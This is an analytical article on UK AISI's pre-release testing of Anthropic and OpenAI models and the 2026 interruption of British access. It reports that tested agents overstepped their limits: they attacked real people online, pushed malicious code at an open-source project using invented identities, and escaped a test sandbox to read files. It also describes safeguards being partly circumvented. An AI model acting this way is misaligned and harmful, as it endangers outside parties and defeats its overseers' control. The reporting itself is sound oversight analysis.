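UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level cyber tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Eighteen months earlier, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved about a third of the apprentice-level tasks. The institute had also built "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company that it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6,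 the next best model.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected networks once inside, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The finding is alarming, and it is specific enough for a company's security staff to use.

Testing also continued after the announcement. In May The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed all the institute's attack simulations. UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. When abilities grow that fast, a single test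 before release goes out of date quickly, which is a good argument for the continuing access that the American agreements provided for in 2024.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went only to vetted partners. This time Anthropic named the British testers, and its *System Card* (2026) for the two models has four sections on UK AISI's work, covering cyber abilities, the strength of the cyber safeguards, the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) and how well people can monitor its reasoning. The card has no section on CAISI, but Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists CAISI among its outside evaluators, alongside UK AISI and METR.

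Anthropic quoted UK AISI's conclusions verbatim in the two cyber sections. The institute had tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found them about as capable as Mythos Preview. The model completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. In a new simulation with some basic defences, which no model had yet completed, it got as far as step 21 of 23. It reached two of seven milestones on the industrial simulation, and the institute drew no strong conclusion from that result.

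UK AISI tested the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. This avoided the doubt raised by the "near-final" June model, about whether the tested version matched the released one. The testers had partly overcome the cyber safeguards but could not yet do so reliably on long tasks. They described these as interim results from a compressed period of testing, and they were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

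By then, Anthropic had made outside testing a formal part of its procedures. It wrote that external evaluators' results contribute to its decisions about risk and model launches, a claim it had not made about UK AISI's test in June 2024. The unfinished work on Fable 5 suggests that the company would take the institute's findings into account but would not necessarily wait for them. UK AISI still described the collaboration as voluntary. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 later in 2026 without first giving the institute a chance to test it.

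## How UK access was interrupted and restored in autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. The following week, the Financial Times revealed that UK AISI had not tested the model before its launch. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) reported the newspaper's finding that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, although it had given similar American organisations access.

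*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Kelly and Jones, 2026) described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. That can only be true of the period since June 2024, because Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024 without a UK test. Even for the later period, the claim is hard to check, because UK AISI has published evaluations of only some Claude models and the government gives no full list of those it has tested.

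People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute. The Cabinet Office said only that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". eWeek noted that neither side disclosed whether British researchers would receive the model later.

### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

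The request seems to have affected more than Mythos 5.1. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover these models too, which would make Opus 5.5 the second model in a month that Anthropic had kept from the institute. Neither company had confirmed this to Kelly by publication.

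UK AISI could still study American models after their release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, and UK AISI published an evaluation of the model on 28 September, four days after Politico's story. The institute found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It may have started this work before the release, but it published the finding more than three weeks afterward.

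On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give the British government early access without going against the White House (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Citing the Telegraph, Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) adds that the change followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and also covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind.

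Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while Politico and Reuters described a request. The difference may have been small in practice. In June the US government had imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively barred foreigners from using either model. By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. After these interventions, a company that had been subject to them would probably not treat a White House request as optional.

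### The incident during UK AISI's cyber tests

Some weeks before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, the model's predecessor had misbehaved in the institute's tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

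UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent from succeeding.

The institute had helped create the conditions for this. To test the models' full capabilities, it had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It wrote that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Staff had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that they seemed impossible to solve within the rules, and nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone. These mistakes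 do not fully explain the agent's behaviour, because it also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

UK AISI was also slow to detect the behaviour, which began on 25 July. Staff noticed it only on 28 July, through general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the test, and then stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute published its account on 4 August, the same day Axios published *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute promised tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring, and on 1 October it reported on the security changes it had made so far.

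### Why Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has not disclosed its reason, but the most likely explanation is the US government's position. A senior administration official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", and Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request. Anthropic also wrote in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners", which supports this explanation.

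According to Butcher, a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic launched the model on September 1, so the order could have caused the omission only if it came that day or earlier. The official's claim about every new model is also hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when UK AISI had tested early versions of Mythos 5 before release. Perhaps US agencies had gone first then too, or perhaps the policy was newer than the official suggested.

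Anthropic also described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", which excludes a British institute. This restriction alone does little to explain the interruption. As eWeek pointed out, Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations after a government review, and UK AISI was still allowed to test it. If the US government had a say in who could use Mythos 5.1, as Anthropic's announcement implies, the restriction was probably another result of the government's position rather than a separate reason for the interruption.

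The evidence that the July incident caused the interruption is mostly its timing. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the incident and tightened containment and monitoring, so it might have wanted to keep a new model away from a laboratory that had just lost control of the old one. However, Anthropic acknowledged that the model's behaviour had contributed to the incident, along with failures in security controls. It also allowed some outside testing, and reported that an unnamed external partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment.

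The incident could equally have been a reason to involve UK AISI, which knew more than most outsiders about how Mythos 5 went wrong. By Anthropic's own measure, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. An independent tester could usefully have checked that improvement before launch. On 23 October the institute published a further analysis of the incident and noted that Anthropic had made a separate one, so the two were evidently still working on the matter in parallel.

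### Which government should test first

In June 2024 UK AISI tested first and passed its results to Washington. In September 2026 the White House wanted US agencies to finish their tests before the British could begin. The official who spoke to Politico said this was because "they're American companies". According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

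This concern is reasonable for a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software, because a government would want to repair its own systems before more people, even friendly ones, could use it. But the argument is much weaker for a model that a company is about to sell to the public. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic made generally available, uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but has stronger safeguards. Withholding Fable 5.1 from a few British government testers would do little to protect American networks once any customer could start looking for ways round those safeguards.

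The Bletchley testing statement gives the American argument some support, since it gave governments a role in the outside evaluation of models "developed within their countries". The Seoul commitments also list home governments among the possible testers. The White House had a strong case on who is mainly responsible for having these models tested.

Neither text gives the home government a right to test first or exclude others, though. Under the Bletchley wording, a government is to ensure that testing happens, and the US and UK can test at the same time, as their institutes did with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the US had tested first and promptly sent the UK its findings, it would have followed the statement's plan for sharing results. It is not publicly known whether the US sent any findings that September.

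UK AISI and CAISI were still working together in July 2026, when they jointly assessed the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The September request therefore looks more like a White House decision about American models than a breakdown in relations between the two institutes.

Britain's case for early access is that problems are easiest to fix before release. In CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, Narayan described the institute's job as working with developers to find vulnerabilities "and fix them before they are widely used". UK AISI can also find flaws after launch, but by then customers may be relying on the model and attackers may have found the same flaws. When the UK government founded the institute, it gave the broader aim of ensuring that progress in AI did not catch the country off guard.

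The American argument for going first, that a government needs time with a new model to prepare its defences, applies equally to Britain. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Parliament that attackers had used AI tools in a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before (Asharq Al-Awsat, *World at AI 'Tipping Point', UK PM Warns*, 2026). The article does not connect the attack with a model that UK AISI had been unable to test.

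### Access since October

Anthropic's first major release after the reversal came on 9 November. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invited organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work to apply for Mythos through its recently expanded verification programmes. Fable 5.2 was available to everyone.

UK AISI very probably tested this model before release. Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which follows the order of Anthropic's system card, includes in its contents list a section on UK AISI's testing, among those on alignment. The review appeared two days after the launch, so Anthropic must have had UK AISI's results by then, and such a test would be difficult to run and write up in two days. The institute had published nothing about Mythos 5.1 or 5.2 by mid-November. It is not known how long it had with the new model, or whether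 US agencies tested the model first.

On 17 November, after access had returned, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argued in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI relies on the goodwill of AI companies and "can no longer take privileged access for granted". They put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, but it lasted nearly six weeks if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

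The episode also showed that the companies' goodwill may not be enough to secure access. Anthropic had worked closely with UK AISI for two years, and the obstacle in September seems to have come largely from the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it support a British industry of private AI testers and take on neglected research, such as ways to trace what AI agents do. Part of the support for testers would come through Inspect, the institute's free testing software, which evaluators in several countries already use. These ideas are sensible, but they would not replace the early access the institute lost in September, because a private British tester would need the same permission to examine an unreleased American model.

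A legal right of access would be the more direct remedy, but the government does not appear to have proposed one. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported on 8 October that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Telegraph had expected Narayan to announce a narrower measure, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to make operators of critical infrastructure report security breaches involving AI. The government would then learn about attacks, but UK AISI would not get a model to test.

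Even a British law requiring companies to submit models before selling them in the UK might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to organisations in the United States. If the White House had told Anthropic to keep the model in the country, a British legal demand would have conflicted with that instruction, and the company could have avoided the British demand by staying out of the UK market.
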